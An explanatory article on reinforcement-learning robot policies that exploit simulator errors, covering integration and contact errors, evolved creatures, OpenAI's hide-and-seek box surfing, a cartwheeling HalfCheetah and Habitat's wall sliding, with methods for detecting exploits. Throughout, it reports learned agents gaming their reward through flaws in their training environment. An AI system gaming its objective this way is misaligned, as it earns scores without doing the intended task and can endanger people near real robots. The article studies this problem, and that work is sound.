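# Robot policies that exploit errors in their simulators

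## How robot policies are trained in simulation, and what counts as an exploit

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers once wrote policies by hand, but many now use reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. Simulators are approximate, and training sometimes produces a simulator exploit, which is behaviour that earns its reward only because the simulated physics, sensors or timing are wrong. A policy that depends on an exploit can perform very well in simulation but fail on the real robot.

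### Why robots learn in simulation

Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) write in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that a two-legged robot usually needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait through reinforcement learning, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware. The robot would fall constantly, wear out its joints and need somebody standing by to pick it up. A simulated robot can fall without damage, and it runs faster than real time. The simulator also records every position, speed and contact force exactly, which makes a reward easy to compute. In *Isaac Lab*, a description of its own training software, NVIDIA (2025) adds that simulation lets engineers rehearse high-speed collisions and hardware malfunctions, which are hard to reproduce safely with real equipment.

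A policy can be trained directly on a real robot. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot, with deliberately oversized motors, that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own experience. With the simpler of the two learning algorithms tried, it reached 2 to 4 centimetres per second, and someone occasionally had to stop a run to free its legs from the power cable. The same group also trained 2,304 policies in a simulation of the robot, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, which is far more experience than they could have collected on the real one.

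### The training loop

*Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) uses a typical training loop for a small walking robot. Each pass begins with an observation, which consists of how fast the torso is moving and turning, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the position and velocity of the joints, and the previous action. The policy, a neural network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and 8 outputs, turns the observation into an action, which is a set of commands for the joints. The physics engine, which computes motion and contact forces, applies the action and advances the simulation by a short interval. A reward function scores the result, and the loop repeats from the new state. It runs 120 times per simulated second until the robot falls or ten seconds have passed.

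Engineers write the reward as a sum of terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms to train two models of humanoid robot. The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Others reward it for not falling and for lifting its feet properly, or subtract points for a leaning torso, crossed feet, extreme joint positions and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. The episode ends as soon as any part other than a foot touches the ground.

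After a batch of steps comes the policy update. The learning algorithm changes the network's weights slightly, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

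where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward, and the average runs over the episodes that the policy produces. Those episodes also depend on a transition function, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. On a robot, nature supplies the rule. In training, the physics engine does, and the update has no other source of information about how the world works.

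Training runs thousands of copies of this loop at once. The microrobot set-up used 4,096, so ten simulated seconds took about 4.9 million passes through the loop and gave more than eleven hours of single-robot experience. Graphics processors made such numbers practical. NVIDIA's earlier simulator, Isaac Gym, cut training times from days to hours by keeping the physics and the learning on the same chip, and *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cut the time for a walking task to minutes. Seo and colleagues needed 15 minutes on one graphics card. Engineers value the speed because a policy seldom works the first time, so they train it, try it on the robot, correct the simulator and train again.

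### What a simulator approximates

A simulator error is any difference between what the simulator computes and what the real robot and its surroundings would do. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the subject, catalogue more than a dozen sources of such error. Six of them come up again and again:

- The engine replaces continuous motion with time steps, usually of a few milliseconds, and the small errors of each step accumulate over a long task.
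- The contact solver, the part of the engine that computes the forces keeping bodies apart and making them stick or slip, may permit penetration, an overlap of two solid bodies that could not overlap in reality.
- Simulated friction usually follows a simplified law, and some models leave out static friction, the force that a motor must overcome before a resting joint begins to move.
- A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque at once, whereas a real motor lags, has dead zones and weakens as the battery voltage drops.
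- Simulated sensor readings are often exact or carry simple random noise, whereas real sensors drift, drop out and err more in some conditions than in others.
- Real robots have latency, a delay between a sensor reading and the motor's response to it, which many simulators shorten or omit.

Engineers knowingly accept much of this error because more accurate simulations run more slowly. Ha and colleagues describe how early simulators placed virtual springs and dampers between touching bodies, which let the bodies sink well into each other. Stiffer springs reduced the penetration but required smaller time steps, which slowed the simulation. Later engines mostly compute rigid contact directly. Engineers still trade accuracy for speed when they choose an engine. In *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues rate the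 accuracy of MuJoCo, which runs on ordinary processors, as high, and that of PhysX, which runs thousands of copies of a simulation on a graphics processor, as medium.

Researchers sometimes make a simulator inaccurate on purpose to help a policy learn. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) first trained a walking policy for the Apollo humanoid in a simulator without joint friction, latency, or limits on torque and joint speed, because large robots learn badly when random exploratory movements keep hitting the torque limit. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in a simulator they had checked carefully against the robot, and ran only the second policy on the real robot.

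### The sim-to-real gap and the exploit

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap, to keep it apart from the "reality gap" between the simulator and the world, and they define it as

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A simulator can have many errors that don't affect a given policy, so a large reality gap may go with a small performance gap. The absolute value in the formula also hides whether the policy does better in simulation or on the robot. Doing better on the robot is rarely a concern. The problem is a simulated score that is too high, and training pushes toward one because it raises $J_{\text{sim}}$ by any available means. The policy can get better at the task, or it can move into situations where the simulator is, as *Auditing a Learned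 Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) puts it, "wrong in the policy's favour".

Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and one simulator's quirks, and that running it on hardware can then endanger the robot and the people near it. For example, if a walking robot's gait relies on a push that no real floor supplies, the policy will keep issuing the commands that produced the push in training, at full motor strength, even though the robot no longer moves as it did in simulation.

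A simulator exploit is learned behaviour whose success depends on a simulator error, so it can be tested by removing the error and checking whether the behaviour still works. Lupu and colleagues found a clear example in their early experiments with the ant, where some policies earned high reward by jittering the feet very fast, which drove the robot forwards in the simulator but not on the physical robot. They suspected the simulated contact between foot and floor, and changed two MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how damped contacts are. After that, rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide.

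The same test gives a different result when the reward is badly specified. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The simulator modelled the flip correctly, and a real arm can turn over a real block, so the flip would still earn the reward if an engineer corrected every error in the simulator.

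An ordinary sim-to-real gap takes more care to distinguish from an exploit. Lupu and colleagues noticed that their robot's feet ground fine dust out of a wooden floor, which changed the friction. A policy trained for a clean floor might walk worse on a dusty one even if it had never gained anything from the simulator's error. Correcting the friction in the simulator would lower its score there too, so a drop after the correction does not by itself prove an exploit. Retraining in the corrected simulator helps to tell the cases apart. If the gait disappears, its reward came from the error, whereas a gait that returns with only small adjustments was not exploiting it.

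Whether a behavior counts as an exploit can be a matter of degree. A policy trained with slightly too much grip may lengthen its stride because the grip allows it, which could be called an exploit or a mistuned gait. Krakovna and colleagues use a broader definition that counts simulator bugs as a kind of specification gaming. They include a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They treat the training environment as part of the task specification, so a false assumption about physics is a mistake in the specification. That is reasonable for studying how behavior departs from what designers intended, but the narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether to repair the reward or the physics engine.

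### Domain randomization

The usual defence is domain randomization, or training across many simulator settings so that a policy cannot rely on one. Each episode starts with new random values for quantities such as mass, joint friction, motor strength, delay and ground friction, within ranges that the engineers choose. Seo and colleagues also shoved their simulated humanoids every few seconds. Bao and colleagues explain that engineers hope the real robot lies somewhere inside the ranges. Narrow ranges may exclude it, and very wide ones produce over-cautious or unstable policies. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes the same pattern in earlier work, where varying the camera's position in training helped transfer but varying it too much could hinder it. Practitioners disagree about how much to randomize. Morgenstein and colleagues, several of them at the humanoid maker Apptronik,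 say that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice and that teams now prefer to measure the robot more carefully. Seo and colleagues, at Amazon, randomized heavily and found that it made their robots steadier on deployment.

The method offers limited protection against exploits because it varies only the quantities that somebody chose to vary. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this limit applies even to automatic versions, which adjust the ranges as training proceeds. In *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025), up to 4,096 simulated copies of a vehicle each had their own starting state and physical parameters, but all of them shared one physics model and one integration method. An error in those shared parts is present in every copy, so a policy can rely on it throughout training.

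### Three questions for any alleged exploit

Reports of simulator exploits vary a good deal in how much their authors checked. Three questions sort them:

1. Did anyone see the exploit in simulation, that is, see the policy succeed by means that real physics would not allow?
2. Did anyone see the policy fail on hardware?
3. Did anyone test the link, by correcting the suspected error and checking whether the behaviour then failed or the robot then did better?

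Seeing an exploit in simulation doesn't show what would happen with a real robot. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), simulated robot arms learned to operate badly modelled objects with moving parts by repeatedly applying force to exploit errors in the objects' physics. The policies succeeded in implausible ways, but the experiment didn't test what the same pushing would do to a real object.

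Failure on hardware doesn't by itself show that a policy exploited its simulator, since policies fail for many reasons. *Physical Atari* (2026) trained a policy directly on a robot for six hours and then moved it to a second robot body. The policy's performance fell, even though the experiment had no simulator to exploit, and recovered with further learning.

Researchers most easily leave untested the link between the simulator's error and the policy's behavior. For the robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), training without constraints produced a small, fast flutter that the real motor did not reproduce. The water model did not distinguish this flutter from a large, slow stroke, and the researchers had fitted its coefficients only to moderate movements. They think the policy exploited the simulator but say their experiments do not prove it; a controlled comparison on hardware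 would settle the question. The evidence for the jittering ant is stronger. Lupu and colleagues saw the success in simulation and the failure on the robot, and changed the contact settings that they blamed. But they report no scores from those early experiments, and they checked the new settings with rapid motor commands, without describing a second run of the policies that had jittered.

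## Simulated bodies that gained energy or force from solver errors

The jittering ant got its forward push from badly tuned contacts. A simulator can also add energy to a body that touches nothing, because of the way it advances time. A real machine without a power source cannot gain energy, so any such gain is a simulator error. A controller that exploits this error can move a robot faster than its motors could.

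### How a time step creates energy

The simplest way to advance a simulation is the explicit Euler rule. It takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a time step and treats both as constant until the end. Consider a mass on a frictionless spring that oscillates at $\omega$ radians per second. With a time step of $h$ seconds, the rule gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

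where $x$ is the distance from the rest position and $v$ is the velocity. The energy of a mass $m$ on this spring is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. Putting the new position and velocity into that formula makes the terms in $xv$ cancel, and leaves

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right) E_n$$

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. For example, a 1-kilogram mass on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre has $\omega = 100$ rad/s. With a step of 2 milliseconds, $\omega h = 0.2$ and the energy grows by 4% a step. After 100 steps, or a fifth of a second, the energy is about fifty times its starting value and the mass moves about seven times as fast.

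On a graph with $\omega x$ along one axis and $v$ along the other, the true motion traces a circle. Each Euler step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. The next step starts from there, so the distance from the center keeps growing.

A 1-millisecond step cuts the energy gain to 1% per step, but the energy still grows about sevenfold in the same fifth of a second. Frequency matters just as much as step size. With the original 2-millisecond step, a slow swing at 10 rad/s gains only 4% over all 100 steps. An engineer watching ordinary motion in such a simulator may miss the error, which becomes large only when something vibrates.

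Other integration rules change the result a great deal, and some need hardly any extra computing. The semi-implicit Euler rule updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The physics engine DART works this way by default, according to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*. The implicit Euler rule uses the force at the end of the step, and the fourth-order Runge-Kutta rule, or RK4, combines four estimates of the force within each step. For the same spring and the same 2-millisecond step, the four rules give these energies, as multiples of the starting value:

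| Rule | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.04 | about 50 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | within about 10% of the start | within about 10% of the start |
| Implicit Euler | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| RK4 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 |

The implicit rule is safer because its error removes energy from the spring. The semi-implicit rule is safe only while $\omega h$ is below 2. Above 2, the spring's energy also grows without bound. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, lists the semi-implicit rule as better at conserving energy than explicit Euler but unstable for stiff systems.

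No commonly used rule is exact for robots, which are more complicated than a single spring. According to MuJoCo's documentation, an elaborate pendulum used as a test model conserves energy well under RK4, loses energy under the engine's fully implicit rule, and quickly diverges under two others. The developers recommend one of those two, implicitfast, for most models because it balances stability and speed. They also warn that a fast-spinning, lopsided body can gain energy if the engine treats gyroscopic forces explicitly, and they have added a correction for bodies that move freely on their own.

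Contact can also add energy, even under a good rule. Suppose a 1-kilogram foot comes down at 1 metre per second on a floor that the engine models as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. If a time step begins with the foot just above the floor, the engine detects no contact and applies no force, so 2 milliseconds later the foot is 2 millimetres inside the floor and still moving at full speed. The floor spring now holds 0.02 joules, but the foot has lost none of its 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, so the total has risen by 4%. The added energy grows with the square of the time step, so a step ten times longer could add a hundred times as much.

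### From free energy to speed

An energy error alone only makes a body shake or fly apart. Training turns the error into useful motion because it keeps whatever raises the score. Early in training, some random commands shake a limb faster than others. If the shaking gains energy while the limb is pushing on ground or water, the body travels a little further, and the update makes those commands more likely. The energy gained per step rises with the square of the frequency, so faster shaking raises the score more and more until the motors or the simulator fail.

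Simulated bodies can also come to exploit solver errors without reinforcement learning. In digital evolution, a program scores a population of designs, copies the best with random changes and repeats. Karl Sims used this method in 1994 to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose joints were driven by small neural networks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Sims co-authored, reports that his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some of the creatures he bred for swimming evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which made integration errors accumulate and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

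Creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited a different error, in the collision-handling code. When a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the engine threw it into the air. Sims corrected both faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. This is fair evidence that the errors had supported the earlier behaviour, although the account gives no speeds or jump heights before and after the repairs.

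Sims also had trouble with creatures that were simulated correctly. When he scored land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. A real tower would also pick up speed as it toppled. Sims fixed this by changing the task rather than the physics, letting each creature settle before scoring began.

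The soft robots that Nick Cheney and his co-workers evolved were much closer to the worked example of the foot. To save computing time, their simulator chose its time step according to the number of cells in the body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. At the resulting long step, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the upward force that corrected the overlap gave the robots energy, making them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by adding damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and adjusting the time-step calculation. Because they made all three changes, we can't tell from their account which mattered most.

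An error can also help a controller by making a force disappear. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a braking force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero. Because the score penalised stress on the aircraft and the pilot, zero force looked ideal. Lehman and colleagues note that the real landing would have been terrible.

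### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that a team mostly at OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents were spheres that could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. At each step, hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise; seekers earned the reverse. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

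After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues trace this "box surfing" to the agents' movement action, which applies a force directly to an agent's body whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore push itself along and take the box with it. Nobody could do this with a real box, because a person standing on one can push forward only by pushing the box backward.

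The cause was therefore the design of the action, not the way MuJoCo integrates motion and solves contacts. The engine correctly moved a body under a force that should not have existed. OpenAI published the environment's code, so anyone can check this explanation. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Two of the paper's six stages of strategy, surfing and the defence against it, depend on a force that no real agent would have.

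The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent them through the walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection of evolutionary anecdotes, quotes a post in which OpenAI attributes this to abuse of MuJoCo's contact physics, without naming a particular setting. A likely explanation, though only a guess, is that MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so a hard enough push drives one body into another, and once the ramp is far enough in, the shortest way out is on the far side. Packt Hub's summary of the project adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

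Another trick on OpenAI's list relied on the endless floor in an early version, not on contact. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the play area and penalising agents that went too far outside it.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

HalfCheetah is a standard test problem for learning algorithms in which a flat, two-legged simulated animal must run to the right as fast as it can. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) used it to test automatic tuning of PETS, an algorithm that learns a predictive model from its own experience and uses that model to plan its actions. MuJoCo then simulates the actions and supplies the score, so this exploit differs from cases in which an agent exploits errors in a learned model.

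Some of the tuned agents stopped running and began to cartwheel. With one tuning method, the five best agents averaged a total reward of around 50,000 over a 1,000-step episode, against roughly a tenth of that for settings tuned by a human expert. The reward is essentially forward speed in metres per second, so 50,000 means an average of about 50 metres per second, compared with about 30 for a real cheetah at a sprint.

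In some runs, the simulated robot moved so fast that the simulation overflowed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post by Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), describes how stumbling turned into a cartwheel and how chained cartwheels built up speed until MuJoCo warned that the simulation was unstable. The example warning in the post comes about 40 simulated seconds into an episode.

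The cartwheel was hard to find because an agent had to fall over first. One tuning method sent agents back to an earlier checkpoint whenever their score dropped sharply. When the researchers used it to tune the planner, it produced reliable runners that scored about 10,000 but never learned to roll. A method that discards temporary failures can therefore miss an exploit that a search that continues through them can find.

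The cause of the extreme speed remains unclear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a bug that lets the forward speed rise without limit, but they place the bug in MuJoCo in one passage and in the HalfCheetah environment in another. The overflow shows that the numbers had left the range the engine can handle, but not that the whole cartwheel was unphysical, since a real body can cartwheel. Some of the speed may come from motors with a limit on torque but none on speed. Replaying the same actions with a much smaller time step, and then with realistic motors, would separate the effect of solver errors from that of the motors. Comparing the body's energy with the work its motors have done would also help.

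### Torque, power and real robots

Most of these agents never had a physical counterpart, so they are evidence of the exploit but not of failure on hardware. The closest match that reached a real robot is the jittering ant, which, like Cheney's soft robots, moved by vibrating against the simulated floor.

Motors are another place to look, because a simulator can easily give a motor more power than it has. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by turning speed. A real electric motor loses torque as it speeds up, and in the simplest model the available torque falls in a straight line from its stall value $\tau_0$ to zero at the no-load speed $\omega_0$:

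$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

If a motor's torque falls linearly from $\tau_0$ at stall to zero at its no-load speed $\omega_0$, its power peaks at $\tau_0\omega_0/4$. A small servo with a stall torque of 4 newton-metres and a no-load speed of 5 radians per second can therefore deliver at most 5 watts. If the simulator limits only the torque, the same servo can deliver 80 watts at 20 radians per second, and a policy can learn kicks or jumps that need the extra power.

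*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project, comes close to being an example on real hardware. The researchers trained small humanoid football robots, 51 centimetres tall, in MuJoCo with ideal motors that produced exactly the torque requested. On the real robots, the learned behaviour was very sensitive to battery charge, which limited play to 5 to 10 minutes at a time. The researchers needed several reward terms, including a penalty on knee torque, to improve transfer to the real robots.

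This doesn't show that a policy exploited impossible torque. A motor may be able to produce a torque that its gears can't withstand for long, in which case the simulator's error was to leave out wear. The finished policy also transferred fairly well. The real robot walked 13% faster than the simulated one, turned 11% more slowly, kicked 5% more slowly and took 28% longer to get up. In a test of standing up and scoring within ten seconds, the real robot succeeded 29 times out of 50, compared with 35 in simulation.

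Excess power in a simulator does not guarantee better performance. Haarnoja and colleagues compare their football robot with earlier controllers that another team had optimised for a simulated version of the same machine. That team described the simulated motors as unrealistically powerful, but the simulated robot walked at 0.45 metres per second and the real one at 0.57.

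## Navigation robots that slid along walls

Simulators for indoor navigation often leave out forces. Habitat, a simulator from Facebook AI Research, treats a robot as an upright cylinder and moves it over a navigation mesh, a map of the places on the floor where the cylinder fits. The rooms come from 3D scans of real buildings. When the robot drives into a wall, Habitat slides it along the wall by default, as many video games do so that players can steer smoothly.

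Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, found that trained policies used the simulator's wall sliding to cut through space that no robot could cross. Their real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

### How sliding shortens a path

The task was point-goal navigation, in which a robot in a building it has never seen must reach a spot given by its distance and direction. At each step the policy chooses to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

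Success rate ignores how long the robot took to get there, so researchers also report success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that succeeds by travelling 5 metres when the shortest path is 4 metres scores 0.8 for that episode.

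If a forward step would end outside the navigation mesh, Habitat searches a small circle around the step for the permitted point nearest to the intended one and puts the robot there. If the robot meets a long straight wall at 30 degrees, that point is about 22 centimetres further along the wall, so the robot still moves nearly nine-tenths of the intended distance while pushing into the wall. With sliding switched off, the robot stays where it was.

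Sliding is a bigger problem at the corner of a box, where the nearest permitted point may be around the corner and the robot can get there in one step. Habitat measures the distance travelled as a straight line between the two positions, and near a corner that line runs through the box. The measured path can therefore be shorter than the shortest legal one. The formula caps each episode's score at 1, but distance saved at one corner can still offset a detour elsewhere.

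### Nine policies in a lab and its replica

Kadian and colleagues tested whether simulated scores predicted real ones. They set up a 6.5-by-10-metre room with tall cardboard obstacles in three layouts, from easy to hard. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Their software let them switch the same code between the simulated robot and the real one by changing a single line.

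Nine policies each trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned homes. Three used a colour camera, three used a depth camera, and three used depth that a neural network estimated from colour images. For each kind of input, one policy trained with sliding on and perfectly accurate movement. The other two trained with sliding off and with random movement errors based on measurements of a real LoCoBot, one at half strength and the other at full strength.

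Each policy drove between five pairs of points in each layout, three times per pair. The 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, and the 405 matching runs in simulation took less than a minute. A laser scanner tracked the real robot to within about 7 centimetres, well under the 20-centimetre limit for success. The researchers ended each run, real or simulated, after 200 steps or 40 collisions.

### The correlation measure

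Kadian and colleagues summarised the comparison with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' scores in simulation, $s_i$, and their scores on the robot, $r_i$:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the policies. A value near 1 means that policies that score higher in simulation tend to score proportionally higher on the robot, while a value near 0 means that simulated scores do little to predict real ones.

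Take three invented policies and two invented simulators, with these success rates:

| Policy | Robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

For simulator 1, SRCC is 0.008/0.016 = 0.5. Simulator 2 has an SRCC of exactly 1, although every score in it is half the real one. SRCC therefore measures how well a simulator compares policies, and a simulator can do that well despite a large sim-to-real gap.

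Simulator 1 also ranks C above B, although B performs better on the real robot. *SimFoundry* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation does not directly measure such ranking reversals. Simply counting them also has a weakness, because swapping two nearly equal policies does less harm than swapping a good one with a bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric finds the largest real-world performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks against it, then averages these gaps over all policies. In simulator 1, the gaps are 0 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, so the average is 0.13.

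### Results with and without sliding

Kadian and colleagues first tested the nine policies under the rules of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation, with the robot's size, camera and actions adjusted to match LoCoBot. They then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC.

| Measure | Sliding on (2019 challenge) | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
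| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Ranking reversals by SPL, out of 36 pairs | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. The simulated scores were so close together that there was little variation to correlate with the real results. The reversals that disappeared were also the serious ones. In the average SPL scores for the nine policies, the largest real-world gap between two policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from 0.20 to 0.09, and the mean maximum rank violation fell from about 0.11 to about 0.04.

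The search also varied the strength of the random movement errors from zero to the full measured level in steps of a tenth, which gave 22 combinations with sliding on or off. The best combination and the 2019 settings both had no movement errors, so the two columns of the table differ only in sliding. Adding realistic movement errors made the predictions worse when sliding was off. The researchers suspected that their model of these errors was too simple, or that the robot and surroundings used to measure the errors differed too much from their own.

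The improved figures are probably a little too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same policies and room they used to report the result. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only nine policies. A standard 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and one around 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97. Both figures use the same robot runs, so the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, but the second decimal place means little. The predictions held for a policy's average score but not for individual routes through the room.

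Researchers have since computed similar figures for navigation in homes and for robot arms, and the results vary widely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real scores for picking up objects. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58 for nine arm-control models, depending on the measure. Simulated and real results agreed least on tasks that needed precise alignment or complicated contact. A low correlation can therefore come from physics that the simulator models poorly, even if no policy has learned to exploit it. Aljalbout and colleagues consider a low correlation a problem even when the robots perform well, because engineers cannot tell whether an improvement in simulation will carry over to real robots.

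### Exploit, failure and remedy

Few studies of simulator exploits answer all three questions this case raises, but Kadian and colleagues come close. They saw the exploit in simulation by tracing a policy's path through an obstacle. They ran the same policies on hardware and recorded lower scores. When they removed the suspected error, the simulated scores moved closer to the real ones.

The individual results are less dramatic than the summary. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Averaging their SPL scores by how the policies trained gives a milder picture:

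| Policies | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

On average, the policies trained with sliding did slightly better on the robot than the others. Their scores fell more when the simulated walls stopped them instead of letting them slide (0.20 against 0.13), which is consistent with them having learned to rely on sliding. But policies trained without sliding also gained from it during testing, because a robot that brushes a wall by accident slides forward just as one that has learned to aim for the wall does. Much of the inflation in the 2019 scores therefore did not require a learned exploit.

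The policies trained with sliding were also trained without movement errors, so the training conditions differed in two ways. The results also depended on the type of camera. Among the depth-camera policies, the one trained without sliding and with full movement errors scored 0.74 on the robot, the best of all nine policies, while the one trained with sliding scored 0.64. Among the colour-camera policies, the one trained with sliding scored highest, at 0.61, and the next best scored 0.44.

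Kadian and colleagues tested a remedy that changed the testing simulator but not the policies, and it made the simulated scores more trustworthy. Their test did not show whether a policy trained without sliding drives a real robot better. To find out, researchers would have to train pairs of policies that differ only in whether sliding was allowed, then run both on the robot.

### Sliding after 2019

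The organisers of the next competition responded to the finding by making collisions stop the robot, as AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) announced. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same change for the object-search track and lists MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson as other simulators that allowed sliding by default. Some of the original team also turned sliding off in later work, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Truong, Chernova and Batra, 2021). They kept the limits of 200 steps and 40 collisions, but the pandemic forced them to use a second simulated setting instead of a real robot.

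The best entry in the 2020 point-goal track succeeded in 28% of episodes. The ban on sliding cannot account for all of the failures, because the organisers also removed the sensor that gave the robot its exact position, added errors to its movements and cameras, and made its body wider. The runner-up team's experiments in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) suggest how much the position sensor mattered. Their policy succeeded in 95% of episodes when it was given its exact position, while a version trained and tested without any position information succeeded in 10%. The second policy covered most of the distance to the goal but often stopped in the wrong place.

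Habitat kept sliding on by default. AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration*, the reference page for the simulator's settings, lists it as an option named allow_sliding, which researchers have to switch off. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the public code of six navigation methods and found that five had switched sliding off. The exception was FGPrompt, a method for image-goal navigation, in which the robot must find the place where a given photograph was taken. Its code contained a file that turned sliding off, but the program did not appear to use it. Monaci and colleagues ran the code and confirmed that the simulated robots slid.

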